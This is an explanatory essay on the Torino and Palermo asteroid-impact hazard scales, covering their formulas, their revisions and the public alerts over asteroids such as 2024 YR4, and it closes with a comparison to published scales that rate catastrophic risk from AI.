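# The Torino asteroid-impact scale as a template for communicating AI catastrophe risk

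## How do the Torino and Palermo scales rate an asteroid?

The Torino scale turns the chance and energy of a possible asteroid impact into one number from 0 to 10 and a colour. Specialists also use the more technical Palermo scale, which compares the same impact with the ordinary risk from all other asteroids and comets. Astronomers who find an asteroid passing near Earth often cannot rule out a collision some years ahead. They then have to tell the public about a small chance of very large harm, though the next week's observations will change that chance and few people will look at the calculation. Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence face a similar task, and some have borrowed the Torino scale.

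A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Its impact probability is the calculated chance that it hits Earth on a given date. Observers measure positions imperfectly, so a range of orbits fits the observations, and the impact probability is roughly the share of that range that ends in a collision. The Torino scale is a risk matrix, which is a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other, whose cells carry ratings or colours. Slanted lines separate some of the Torino scale's cells.

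Two further terms cover the worst outcomes. A global catastrophe kills at least about a billion people, as Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger defined it in 2018. They proposed a colour scale that is modelled on the Torino scale and includes AI. Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, estimated that an asteroid 3 kilometres across could kill on the order of a billion people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

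### Origin

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the first version of the Torino scale at a United Nations conference in New York in April 1995, under the name "A Near-Earth Object Hazard Index". Remo and Haubold later credited the conference with giving work on the hazard a scientific basis and an international framework. Binzel revised the index over the next four years. In June 1999 a workshop in Turin adopted the new version and named it after the city, Torino in Italian. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) endorsed it on 22 July.

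Binzel created the Torino scale partly to prevent press coverage like the New York Post's March 1998 headline about the asteroid 1997 XF11, "Kiss your asteroid goodbye", according to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*. He told NASA's *A Richter Scale for Cosmic Collisions* (1999) that it was difficult to work out how much anxiety an approaching object deserves when an impact is improbable but its consequences are severe. Publicity for the scale often compared it to the Richter scale for earthquakes, but the comparison is loose because a Richter value describes an earthquake that has happened, while a Torino value describes what astronomers know, on a given day, about an impact that will probably never happen. IAU's *Dealing With the Impact Hazard* (1999) warned from the start that a newly found asteroid might temporarily be placed in a higher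 class, and that this would only signal a need for better observations.

### The two inputs

The Torino scale rates an asteroid by its impact probability and its kinetic energy in megatons of TNT. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* compares an asteroid the size of a basketball court to a one-megaton nuclear bomb, and describes a kilometre-wide one as tens of thousands of times more explosive.

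An asteroid's impact energy is half its mass times the square of its impact speed, and astronomers know the speed much more precisely than the mass. They calculate the speed from the orbit. Earth's gravity accelerates the asteroid as it approaches, so the square of the impact speed equals the square of the approach speed plus the square of Earth's escape velocity, 11.18 km/s. For a few weeks in early 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a chance above 1 percent of hitting Earth in December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) gives its approach speed as 13 km/s and its impact speed as 17 km/s, which agrees with the formula.

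Astronomers usually have to infer an asteroid's mass from its brightness alone, and a small pale rock can look as bright as a large dark one. They assume a reflectivity to get a diameter, then a density to get a mass. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002), which introduced the Palermo scale, notes that the darker types of asteroid, which are larger than they look, also tend to be less dense. Errors in the assumed reflectivity and density therefore partly cancel, and the mass estimate is usually accurate to within a factor of about two. For 2024 YR4, the standard assumptions gave a diameter of 55 metres, a mass of about 220,000 tonnes and, at 17 km/s, an energy of about eight megatons, the figure that R&D World reported.

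### Eleven levels, five colours

The Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) publishes the official table, *Torino Scale*. In the table below, the third column gives the numerical boundaries, and the last column condenses the CNEOS wording, in use since a 2005 revision.

| Level | Colour and zone | Probability and energy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
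| 0 | White, No Hazard | Below the lowest diagonal, or under 1 megaton at any probability | Effectively no chance of collision, or an object too small to do more than rare damage |
| 1 | Green, Normal | Under 1%, between the lowest and middle diagonals | Routine discovery, no cause for public attention |
| 2 | Yellow, Meriting Attention by Astronomers | Under 1%, between the middle and upper diagonals | Somewhat close pass, still no cause for public concern |
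| 3 | Yellow | 1% to 99%, 1 to 100 megatons | Possible local destruction; public attention merited if less than a decade away |
| 4 | Yellow | 1% to 99%, over 100 megatons, below the upper diagonal | Possible regional devastation; public attention merited if less than a decade away |
| 5 | Orange, Threatening | 1% to 99%, above the upper diagonal, under 100,000 megatons | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
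| 6 | Orange | Under 1%, above the upper diagonal | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | 1% to 99%, over 100,000 megatons | Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red, Certain Collisions | Over 99%, 1 to 100 megatons | Local destruction |
| 9 | Red | Over 99%, 100 to 100,000 megatons | Regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | Over 99%, over 100,000 megatons | Global climatic catastrophe |

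The diagonal lines on the Torino chart weigh an impact's energy against its probability. Along each line, the energy in megatons multiplied by the probability to the power of 3/2 is constant, at 0.0001 for the lowest line, 0.1 for the middle one and 100 for the upper one. An impact with a thousand times the energy therefore reaches the same line at a hundredth of the probability. For example, a one-megaton object rises above level 0 at a probability of about 0.2 percent, and a thousand-megaton object at about 0.002 percent.

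The Torino scale treats large objects more leniently than expected damage would suggest. If ratings followed probability times energy, an object with a thousand times the energy would need only a thousandth of the probability to get the same rating. Chesley and colleagues found that the scale understates the threat from very large impacts and perhaps overstates the threat from smaller ones. They attribute this to the drive for simplicity, since a single number has to reflect both how dangerous an event is and how unusual it is. Binzel wanted the scale to reflect how unusual an event is, and in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) he tied level 1 to probabilities comparable to the chance that any object of the same size strikes in a given year.

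An asteroid's rating can skip levels as its impact probability rises. An eight-megaton object moves from level 0 to level 1 at a probability of about 0.05 percent, then to level 3 at 1 percent, because level 2 begins only above 100 megatons. A much larger object can go from level 2 to level 6. Because the scale has only whole numbers, nearly identical estimates can also produce different ratings. Borzych reports that when the three centres that calculate impact probabilities first assessed 2024 YR4, their results were around 0.05 percent and within 20 percent of one another. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian centre NEODyS rated it level 1, while CNEOS rated it level 0.

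Level 10, the top of the Torino scale, covers disasters of very different sizes. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs released an estimated hundred million megatons, and an impact with a thousandth of that energy would also be rated 10. A disaster that sets civilization back and one that ends humanity therefore get the same number. This matters little for asteroids, since any level 10 would call for everything governments could do.

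An asteroid's Torino number does not depend on how soon the impact might come, although the advice that CNEOS attaches to some levels does. At level 6, for example, the advice includes contingency planning if the encounter is less than three decades away. Chesley and colleagues noted that an impact in 90 days and one in 90 years can get the same score. Binzel's remedy was to insist that astronomers report the number "inseparably" with the date of the encounter. The scale also covers only the next hundred years, so asteroid 1950 DA, which has a possible impact in 2880, has no Torino value.

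### The Palermo scale

The Torino scale did not suit specialists who had to decide which of many possible impacts deserved telescope time, because nearly all of those impacts rated 0 and the scale could not rank them further. Chesley and colleagues said the scale's simplifications made it better for the public, but for their own profession they wanted a continuous number that accounted for the impact date.

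Their starting point was the background risk, the average chance of an impact at least as large from any object over the same period. For the yearly rate they fitted a simple curve to estimates that Clark Chapman and David Morrison had published in 1994, which rested largely on the craters of the Moon:

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year, with E in megatons.

The Palermo value is then

PS = log10[p / (f × T)],

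where p is the impact probability and T the number of years until the possible impact. The fraction inside the logarithm compares the chance of this particular collision with the chance that some other object of at least the same energy hits first. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, JPL's reference page, explains the values. At −2 the impact is only 1 percent as likely as a background impact in the intervening years. At 0 the two are equally likely, and at +2 the impact is a hundred times as likely as the background. JPL treats values below −2 as having no likely consequences, values between −2 and 0 as grounds for careful monitoring, and positive values as grounds for some concern. Where an object has several possible impact dates, astronomers add up the fractions before taking the logarithm.

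Chesley and colleagues illustrated the effect of the time factor with an extreme case, the large asteroid Eros. They estimated that it has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth around a million years from now. Multiplying that probability by the impact energy gives 160 megatons, far more than for any object on their list, yet the Palermo value is −3.9. The value is low because Earth can expect so many other impacts over a million years that Eros adds little to the total risk.

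2024 YR4 makes a more useful example. On 18 February 2025 its probability peaked at 3.1 percent, with 7.84 years to go until 22 December 2032. At eight megatons the calculation runs:

- f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 per year, or one such impact in about 175 years
- f × T ≈ 0.0057 × 7.84 ≈ 0.045
- PS ≈ log10(0.031 / 0.045) ≈ −0.16

So even at its peak, the asteroid was only about 70 percent as likely to hit Earth as an unknown object of the same size or larger was over the same years. ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) gives the peak as −0.20, which is the value the formula gives for ESA's own probability that day, 2.8 percent.

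The same asteroid, 2024 YR4, was rated 3 on the Torino scale, the second-highest level any object has reached. Both ratings were correct. Torino 3 meant that a specific object had at least a 1 percent chance of destroying something the size of a city within a decade, which was worth telling officials. The Palermo value meant that Earth faced a risk of about this size anyway, which ESA chose to stress. But the scales can rank objects in opposite order. ESA's list of the highest Palermo values puts asteroid 2002 NT7 at +0.18, above 2024 YR4, although 2002 NT7 never rose past Torino 1. Its impact was less likely but would have been much larger.

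The Palermo scale's zero point depends on how often asteroids of a given size hit Earth, and estimates of that rate differ widely. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a JPL presentation from the same February, gives an average interval of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size. ESA's figure of "every few centuries" fits the formula. With Farnocchia's interval in place of the formula's, the peak value for 2024 YR4 is about +1.3, which makes an impact some twenty times as likely as the background. The 2002 formula is best treated as a convention. Specialists can use it to compare objects of similar size reliably, whatever the true rate is, but whether an object is more dangerous than the background is less certain than a value given to two decimal places suggests.

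### What the numbers leave out

Binzel acknowledged the limits of his Torino scale in 2000, writing that impact prediction has several dimensions and that there is "no unique or perfect translation" of it into a single number. The Palermo scale adds one dimension that the Torino scale leaves out, the time until the possible impact. Neither scale accounts for where the asteroid would hit or who lives there.

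Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2017), in *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, object that both scales use kinetic energy as a stand-in for harm without calculating the harm. A shallow entry angle makes an explosion in the air more likely than a crater. A porous body breaks up sooner than a dense one, and the same blast does far more damage over a large city than over a desert. They define risk as the product of three factors: the probability of the impact, the number of people exposed, and the share of those people that the impact's effects would kill. To estimate the last two, they need a map of possible impact points, a population map, and separate models for wind, pressure, heat, tsunami and other effects. This takes much more work than assigning a Torino value, but it gives the expected number of deaths, which cannot be calculated from energy alone.

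The ratings also don't show how uncertain their inputs are. Impact probabilities can be off by a factor of ten, though Chesley and colleagues thought the error was generally much smaller. Uncertainty about size matters as much. While 2024 YR4 was at level 3, astronomers could say only that it was probably between 40 and 90 metres across. At a fixed density and speed, its impact energy could be anywhere from about 3 to about 35 megatons. Across that range, the Torino level would have stayed at 3, while the peak Palermo value would have run from roughly −0.5 to +0.3, or from about a third of the background risk to twice the background risk.

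Official warnings include details that the Torino and Palermo ratings omit. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies formed on the United Nations' recommendation, issued a warning for 2024 YR4 in January 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gives the date, the probability and the size range. It also identifies the strip of Earth where the asteroid could fall, from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia, and estimates that blast damage could extend as far as 50 kilometres.

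The Torino scale's one-megaton cut-off can exclude impacts that injure people and damage buildings. In February 2013, a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with an energy of roughly half a megaton. It damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, according to Borzych. Even if astronomers had predicted the collision with certainty, its Torino level would have been 0, "No Hazard". The Palermo formula has no such cut-off, and gives about +2.4 for the same impact if it is certain and a month away. The Torino cut-off is reasonable because small objects strike often and most do no harm, so people would soon ignore a public scale that raised an alert for each one. IAWN uses a lower threshold, issuing a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. A second Chelyabinsk, spotted in time, would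 therefore trigger an international warning while its Torino rating stayed at 0.

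## What happened when the Torino scale was used in public?

*2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on archive images of that asteroid, reports that only three asteroids had risen above level 1 on the Torino scale by March 2026. Apophis reached level 4 in December 2004, 2004 VD17 spent three months at level 2 in 2006, and 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in January 2025. Further observations lowered all three ratings. Public alarm has not matched the ratings, since one of the biggest scares was over an asteroid at level 1 and few people noticed Apophis at level 4.

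### The alarms of 2002 and 2004

A telescope in New Mexico detected the asteroid 2002 NT7, which was up to 2 kilometres across, on 9 July 2002. Two weeks later JPL put its chance of hitting Earth on 1 February 2019 at about 1 in 250,000, and an Italian team put it nearer 1 in 90,000. Sky & Telescope's *No Asteroid Strike in 2019* (2002) reported that both teams rated it Torino 1. British newspapers nevertheless announced that the asteroid was on a collision course. In SpaceRef's *NEO News (07/25/02) Confusion on 2002 NT7* (2002), David Morrison of NASA's Ames Research Center complained of "an orgy of misinformation and confusion" and pointed out that the asteroid's position on 1 February 2019 was uncertain by many millions of kilometres. On 28 July, observations by an Austrian amateur astronomer, Erich Meyer, ruled out the collision.

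The Palermo scale had helped make 2002 NT7 news. Specialists had posted the asteroid's data on technical websites without any announcement, but the asteroid was the first object to get a positive Palermo value, and some journalists built their stories on that. Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, objected that the Palermo scale was only a year old. They compared the claim to calling an air crash in autumn 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century.

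The Palermo value was also barely positive. An asteroid 2 kilometres across releases about a million megatons, and the Palermo value for an impact of that size 16.5 years away is positive only if its probability exceeds about 1 in 130,000. The value for 2002 NT7 was just above zero using the Italian team's odds and just below zero using JPL's. CNN switched to the Torino rating within hours, but Mulligan and Chapman found the later coverage still confusing.

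The asteroid Apophis, then called 2004 MN4, was a more serious case. It is about 335 metres across, and in December 2004 its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7 percent. The alert ended after a few days, when astronomers found the asteroid in archive images from three months before its discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Britt (2005), in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, noted that far fewer people heard about it because most of this happened over Christmas. Astronomers therefore learned little from Apophis about how the public would react to a high rating.

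### The 2005 revision

By then astronomers had rewritten the scale's wording. Critics had said the original was "scaring people", which Binzel called "the opposite of what was intended" in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object programme, worried about NASA's credibility. He told Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, that the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

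The new text appeared in a book chapter in late 2004, and astronomers announced it in April 2005. The original scale had described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". Binzel told Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, that astronomers understood this as a reminder to keep tracking the object, but the public thought astronomers were worried. The new text called level 1 a "routine discovery" and changed levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". For the upper yellow levels, it suggested public attention only if the encounter was less than a decade away. It also emphasised that further tracking would very probably bring the rating down to 0.

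The calculation did not change, so an asteroid would have received the same number before and after the revision. Binzel had also followed the criticism of the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which gave people no idea what to do or when to be concerned. He treated those complaints as if they were about his own scale. Rayl reports that dozens of astronomers contributed to the revision, but does not mention testing the new wording on the public.

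Astronomers had also debated whether to announce possible impacts at all, since nearly all of them are later ruled out. The IAU's working group decided to publish each one after a few days of checking. Binzel accepted that reporters would describe each withdrawn warning as a mistake. He still accepted this twenty years later, telling Griffin in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* that such criticism was "the price for honesty".

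### Peiser's and Marsden's objections

Two prominent critics thought that new wording could not fix the problem. Benny Peiser, a researcher at Liverpool John Moores University, ran CCNet, an internet newsletter that had publicised 2002 NT7's positive Palermo value. He told Britt that both scales flag objects before astronomers have enough data to predict the objects' paths. He thought the public most needed to know how reliable the observations were and how urgent the risk was, rather than the probability or the size.

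Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations. He complained to Adler that the Torino numbers for Apophis had jumped "all over the place from day to day". In 2003 he had proposed an alternative, the "Purgatorio Ratio":

ratio = time the object has been tracked / time until the first possible impact

Marsden considered a possible impact "of no conceivable interest" while the time astronomers had tracked the object, divided by the time left until the impact, was below 0.01. 2002 NT7 was below that threshold when the newspaper stories appeared. Astronomers had tracked it for 15 days, and the possible impact was more than 6,000 days away, which gives a ratio of about 0.0025.

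The ratio would have made much less difference to 2024 YR4. When that asteroid reached level 1 on 30 December 2024, astronomers had followed it for only three or four days and the possible impact was 2,914 days away, a ratio of about 0.001. When it reached level 3 on 27 January 2025, the ratio was about 0.011. Marsden's rule would have kept the asteroid out of the news for its first four weeks, when few people outside astronomy were paying attention, and would have stopped applying a few days before the serious publicity began.

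Binzel replied that Marsden's ratio and the Palermo scale both measure the quality of the information, but people still need a scientist to interpret the result. With the Torino scale, he said, astronomers have done the interpretation in advance. He regarded the tools as complementary. His point about Marsden's ratio is fair, because the ratio includes neither the probability nor the size of an impact. But his reply only partly answers Peiser. Readers learn from the revised wording that a rating will probably fall, but two asteroids with the same Torino number can still have calculated orbits of very different reliability.

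### The 2024 YR4 alert

The fullest record of the scale in use is NASA's review of the 2024 YR4 alert. For the review, Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship in NASA's planetary defence office, interviewed 36 specialists and went through about 900 emails.

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The three monitoring centres soon found that it might hit Earth in December 2032. The risk was so close to the boundary between levels 0 and 1 that CNEOS at first rated it 0 while the other two centres rated it 1. CNEOS also raised its rating to 1 after observations from the next two nights.

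The rating also depended on which instruments were available. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance precisely, but only while it is close. The radar at Goldstone in California could have detected 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, but its operators did not yet know the object mattered. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, told Borzych that observations from Arecibo would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid's rating from ever reaching level 3.

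In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of CNEOS took many orbits that fitted the data so far and simulated what future observations of each would show. He found a 70 percent chance that the impact probability would pass 1 percent. NASA's planetary defence office could therefore warn its leadership about a higher rating in advance.

Around 21 January the three centres' estimates of the impact probability were 0.5, 0.89 and 0.99 percent. Farnocchia told an IAWN meeting on 4 February that the centres' specialists had compared methods and agreed that small differences were acceptable, but that all three estimates should cross 1 percent at the same time. They crossed it on 27 January, and 2024 YR4 moved to level 3. The public got one consistent message, unlike in December, but the date probably reflected coordination as well as the observations.

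At the same meeting, Farnocchia said that the probability would most likely drop below 0.1 percent, but in the worst case could exceed 20 percent before the asteroid faded from view. The probability kept rising for two more weeks. A bright Moon then stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and by the end of this break the asteroid was so faint that only larger telescopes could add much. On 18 February, CNEOS used one new position from each of two telescopes and calculated the peak probability of 3.1 percent, while the Italian centre NEODyS calculated 2.3 percent.

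New data lowered the CNEOS figure to 2.5 percent that same evening. It was below 1 percent by 20 February, and on 24 February NASA reported 0.004 percent.

### Why the probability rose and then collapsed

*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) describes this pattern as typical. On the date of a possible collision, the orbits that fit the observations place the asteroid somewhere along a strip of space that includes Earth. New observations shorten the strip, so Earth takes up a larger share of it, and the impact probability rises as long as Earth remains inside. Once the strip no longer reaches Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing. An asteroid that was going to hit would show the same early rise, so nobody can tell from the rise alone whether an asteroid will hit.

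After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2032, it still had a chance of hitting the Moon on the same day. By June 2025 the estimated probability had risen from 3.8 to 4.3 percent. The Torino scale covers only collisions with Earth, so the asteroid's rating stayed at 0. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor Moon impacts, although debris from one could have damaged satellites.

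de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give figures from which the calculation can be reconstructed. In 2025, the asteroid's predicted position along the strip was uncertain by 23,000 kilometres either way (one standard deviation). Positions that would lead to a Moon impact filled a band about 2,600 kilometres wide, which began 8,500 kilometres from the best estimate. A normal distribution with these values puts about 4.2 percent of the probability inside the band. If new observations had halved the uncertainty and left the best estimate where it was, the chance would have gone up to about 6 percent.

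Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but they found two short opportunities to use the James Webb Space Telescope (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). The telescope's observations on 18 and 26 February 2026 cut the uncertainty to 720 kilometres and moved the best estimate to 20,000 kilometres from the band. De Wit and colleagues now expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 ± 800 kilometres from the Moon's centre. They also ruled out any collision with Earth in the next hundred years.

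D'Abramo wanted people to hear early on how such alerts usually end, so he proposed a second probability, the share of all listed asteroids of a given size that eventually hit Earth. He put it below one in a million for an asteroid as large as Apophis, although monitoring systems had once reported a 1 in 38 chance of impact for an asteroid of that size. The second probability is a good reminder that nearly every listed asteroid misses. It can't replace the calculated probability, though, because it averages over all listed objects, very few of which ever get near 1 in 38.

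### The rating did not trigger the warning

IAWN sent its first real warning to the United Nations on 29 January 2025, two days after the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached Torino level 3. IAWN based the warning on its own 2017 threshold, a 1 percent chance of impact for objects over 10 metres, rather than on the Torino level. The asteroid crossed that threshold and entered level 3 at the same moment. The UN's space office passed the warning to member states the next day.

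An asteroid 2 kilometres across with a 0.5 percent chance of impact would be at level 6 on the Torino scale, a serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe. However, IAWN's rule would not yet require a warning.

Under a separate guideline, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies, recommends that planning for a mission to deflect an asteroid start when the object is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 probably met these conditions, but the group decided on 5 February that it was too early to recommend missions and that it could wait for the next few months of observations with little loss of time. In exercises, planners had traditionally started at Torino level 1. Borzych concluded that this was premature and recommended that future exercises match what the agencies did for 2024 YR4.

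### What the press and the public made of it

Borzych judged the public communication generally successful. NASA and ESA gave consistent information, and most of the well over 100 news reports that drew on NASA were accurate. Journalists repeatedly asked why the probability kept changing. An amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate map of where the asteroid might fall, but a newspaper redrew it so that the strip of possible impact sites crossed several countries not on the original. Some smaller newspapers then spread the wrong version.

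The review is NASA's assessment of its own work, and it measures what the press printed rather than what readers understood. Its attached list of coverage also includes several "city-killer" headlines and a video called "Is Asteroid 2024 YR4 going to kill us all?" In a later reflection published by Georgia Tech, the author recalled questions from people who had received accurate information and still did not know what it meant.

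No published experiment or survey appears to have examined how lay people understand the Torino scale. A few years after the scale was adopted, Mulligan and Chapman complained that critics focused on its technical weaknesses and neglected whether it informed the public. They suggested spelling out what each level means for different groups, such as astronomers, emergency managers and ordinary citizens.

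The closest study is a survey of 2,997 people in the United States and Britain by Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*. Respondents ranked sources of information and estimated the likelihood of an asteroid impact. One experiment varied the features of a hypothetical deflection mission, and another varied the side-benefits of spending on planetary defence. Respondents who trusted scientists estimated the risk most accurately, while those who overestimated it were more willing to spend money on planetary defence. These results suggest that who announces a rating matters. They don't show whether people know what a yellow 3 means, or whether they would worry less about a "routine discovery" than about an event "meriting careful monitoring".

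Those questions will matter more as telescopes improve. Between zero and six asteroids a year have reached level 1 since 2002, according to The Planetary Society. Specialists who spoke to Borzych expected from several a year to one a month once the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope are supplying data. IAWN's *Supporting Documents* page links to a graduate student's proposal for a different scale, which "many think would be more useful" for informing the public, but nobody seems to have tested that scale on the public either.

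## How do scales built on the Torino model rate AI?

Two published scales apply the Torino model to AI. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger rate AI red, the second-highest of their six colours. The physicist Tommaso Dorigo gives at least 9 out of 10 to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) whose goals conflict with humanity's. Both ratings are judgements, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from observations the way astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact.

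Turchin and Denkenberger presented their scale in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, published in January 2018 in a special issue of the journal *Futures*. The issue grew out of a 2016 conference in Cambridge. In their introduction to it, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the scale as a tool for policy makers that has to leave out detail. Turchin and Denkenberger also meant it for the public and for researchers who study different risks and need a common way to compare them.

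### The case against bare probabilities

People who warn of human extinction often give a single figure, such as a 10 percent chance that nuclear war kills everyone. In the preprint of their paper, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) object to such figures on four grounds:

- **One-off events.** Extinction can happen only once, so it has no frequency from which to work out a probability. Nobody would be left to record it either, so the historical record makes extinction look rarer than it is.
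- **Little data.** Scientists can calculate the paths of asteroids, but for new technologies they have mainly expert opinions that contradict each other. A 2008 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 19 percent, which is far more precise than the evidence allows.
- **Interacting risks.** The chance that one technology destroys humanity depends on whether another does so first. The risks from AI and synthetic biology may also grow exponentially, so no single yearly figure describes them.
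- **No guidance on priorities.** The Sun will almost certainly become a red giant, yet nobody should spend money on preventing it. A bare probability gives no information about urgency or about whether prevention would work.

Their remedy is to give only rough probabilities, in intervals about two orders of magnitude wide, over a fixed period of 100 years. They chose a century because they considered it the longest period for which forecasts are meaningful. They credit the idea to the Torino scale, which they say has five probability intervals of this width. However, the Torino scale's only fixed probability limits are 1 and 99 percent.

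Wide intervals address false precision well but do less to answer the other three objections, since an interval is still a probability of a one-off event and still leaves out how risks interact. Intervals of two orders of magnitude may also be too narrow for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10. On the Turchin–Denkenberger scale, those answers range from white, the lowest colour, to the edge of red.

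### Six colours for whole classes of risk

The table below gives the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years for each colour, with the example and level of action that Turchin and Denkenberger assign to that colour.

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Example | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Under 0.00001% | Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Asteroid the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs | Minor tax incentives, deployment programmes |
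| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption large enough to cause extinction | Major programmes such as a carbon tax, major public investment |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war that causes extinction | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10% to 100% | AI control problem | Rationing, population control, major command-and-control regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis like that over Cuban missiles in 1962, with a world war about to begin | Extreme war footing, with the economy organised around reducing the risk |

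Red covers only one order of magnitude because Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to distinguish more finely among the most serious risks. They took the levels of action from *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (2014), in which Tonn and Stiefel asked how much societies should do about extinction risks over the next thousand years. Tonn and Stiefel considered upper and lower estimates of the risk and three philosophical views of what people owe future generations. Turchin and Denkenberger kept the six levels of action, shortened the period to a century and tied each level directly to a colour.

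Turchin and Denkenberger's scale differs most from the Torino scale in rating a whole class of risk. It gives a single colour to all asteroids, known and unknown, whereas astronomers give a Torino number to one asteroid and one possible encounter, and usually lower it to 0 within weeks. When 2024 YR4 reached Torino level 3 in January 2025, Turchin and Denkenberger's rating for asteroids would have stayed green unless astronomers had become sure that a large object was coming.

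The scale likewise gives AI as a whole a single colour, so it cannot distinguish a new AI model from the one before it, or a careful developer from a careless one. It also has no routine event after which experts would be expected to revise the rating, such as another night of telescope observations provides for an asteroid. In this respect, the colour resembles the background risk in the Palermo formula more than a Torino number.

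### Rating disasters that leave survivors

Most disasters on the scale would leave survivors, so Turchin and Denkenberger need a way to compare them with extinction. They assume that a global catastrophe has at least a 0.01 probability of leading to human extinction. They put the probability that a collapse of civilization leads to an existential catastrophe at 0.1, because survivors might lack easily mined fuels and minerals, face an unstable climate, or be too few to withstand the next natural disaster.

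They do not print the calculations behind their colours. The following reconstruction applies their two multipliers to their own estimates of each risk.

| Risk | Chance in 100 years | Multiplier | Chance of extinction | Their colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shortfall in global food production | 63% | 0.01 | 0.6% | Orange |
| Full-scale nuclear war | about 10% | 0.1 | 1% | Orange |
| Natural pandemic that kills 10% of people | 10% | 0.01 | 0.1% | Yellow |
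| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01% | Yellow |
| Global warming that kills a billion people | about 1% | 0.01 | 0.01% | Yellow |
| Asteroid impact that causes a global catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0001% | Green |

The first row uses a yearly chance of about 1 percent. The chance of a century without such a shortfall is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. All six results match the published colours, although the pandemic falls exactly on the line between yellow and orange.

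The nuclear row shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. Turchin and Denkenberger cite estimates of 0.02 to 7 percent a year for an accidental war between the United States and Russia, or 2 to 99.9 percent over a century. If every such war ended civilization, the chance of extinction would be 0.2 to 10 percent. The orange interval is wide enough to cover that whole range, so the rating stays the same despite a large disagreement about how likely the war is.

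The multiplier matters more, because changing it can move nuclear war two colours. Turchin and Denkenberger also quote Luke Oman, a co-author of studies of nuclear winter, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. With his figures in place of 0.1, a 10 percent chance of war gives between 0.0001 and 0.001 percent, which is green. Oman was estimating the direct effects of the winter, while the 0.1 also allows for a civilization that never recovers, so both figures can be right. But the paper gives no calculation for the 0.1.

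The rating for the food shortfall is just as sensitive. The paper says that such a shortfall could kill 10 percent of humanity, but the calculation assumes that it always would. If only one shortfall in ten were that deadly, the result would be 0.06 percent, which rates yellow.

### Why AI is red

The multipliers don't affect AI's rating because they apply to disasters smaller than extinction. The paper's detailed grid has five columns for the size of a catastrophe, from a billion deaths to the destruction of every civilization in the visible universe, and a row for each range of probability. Non-aligned AI, meaning a powerful AI system whose goals conflict with human survival or interests, is in the column for the destruction of all life on Earth and the row for a 1 to 10 percent probability in the next century if nobody tries to prevent it. On the paper's own intervals that probability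 is orange, as is synthetic biology, which is in the same row.

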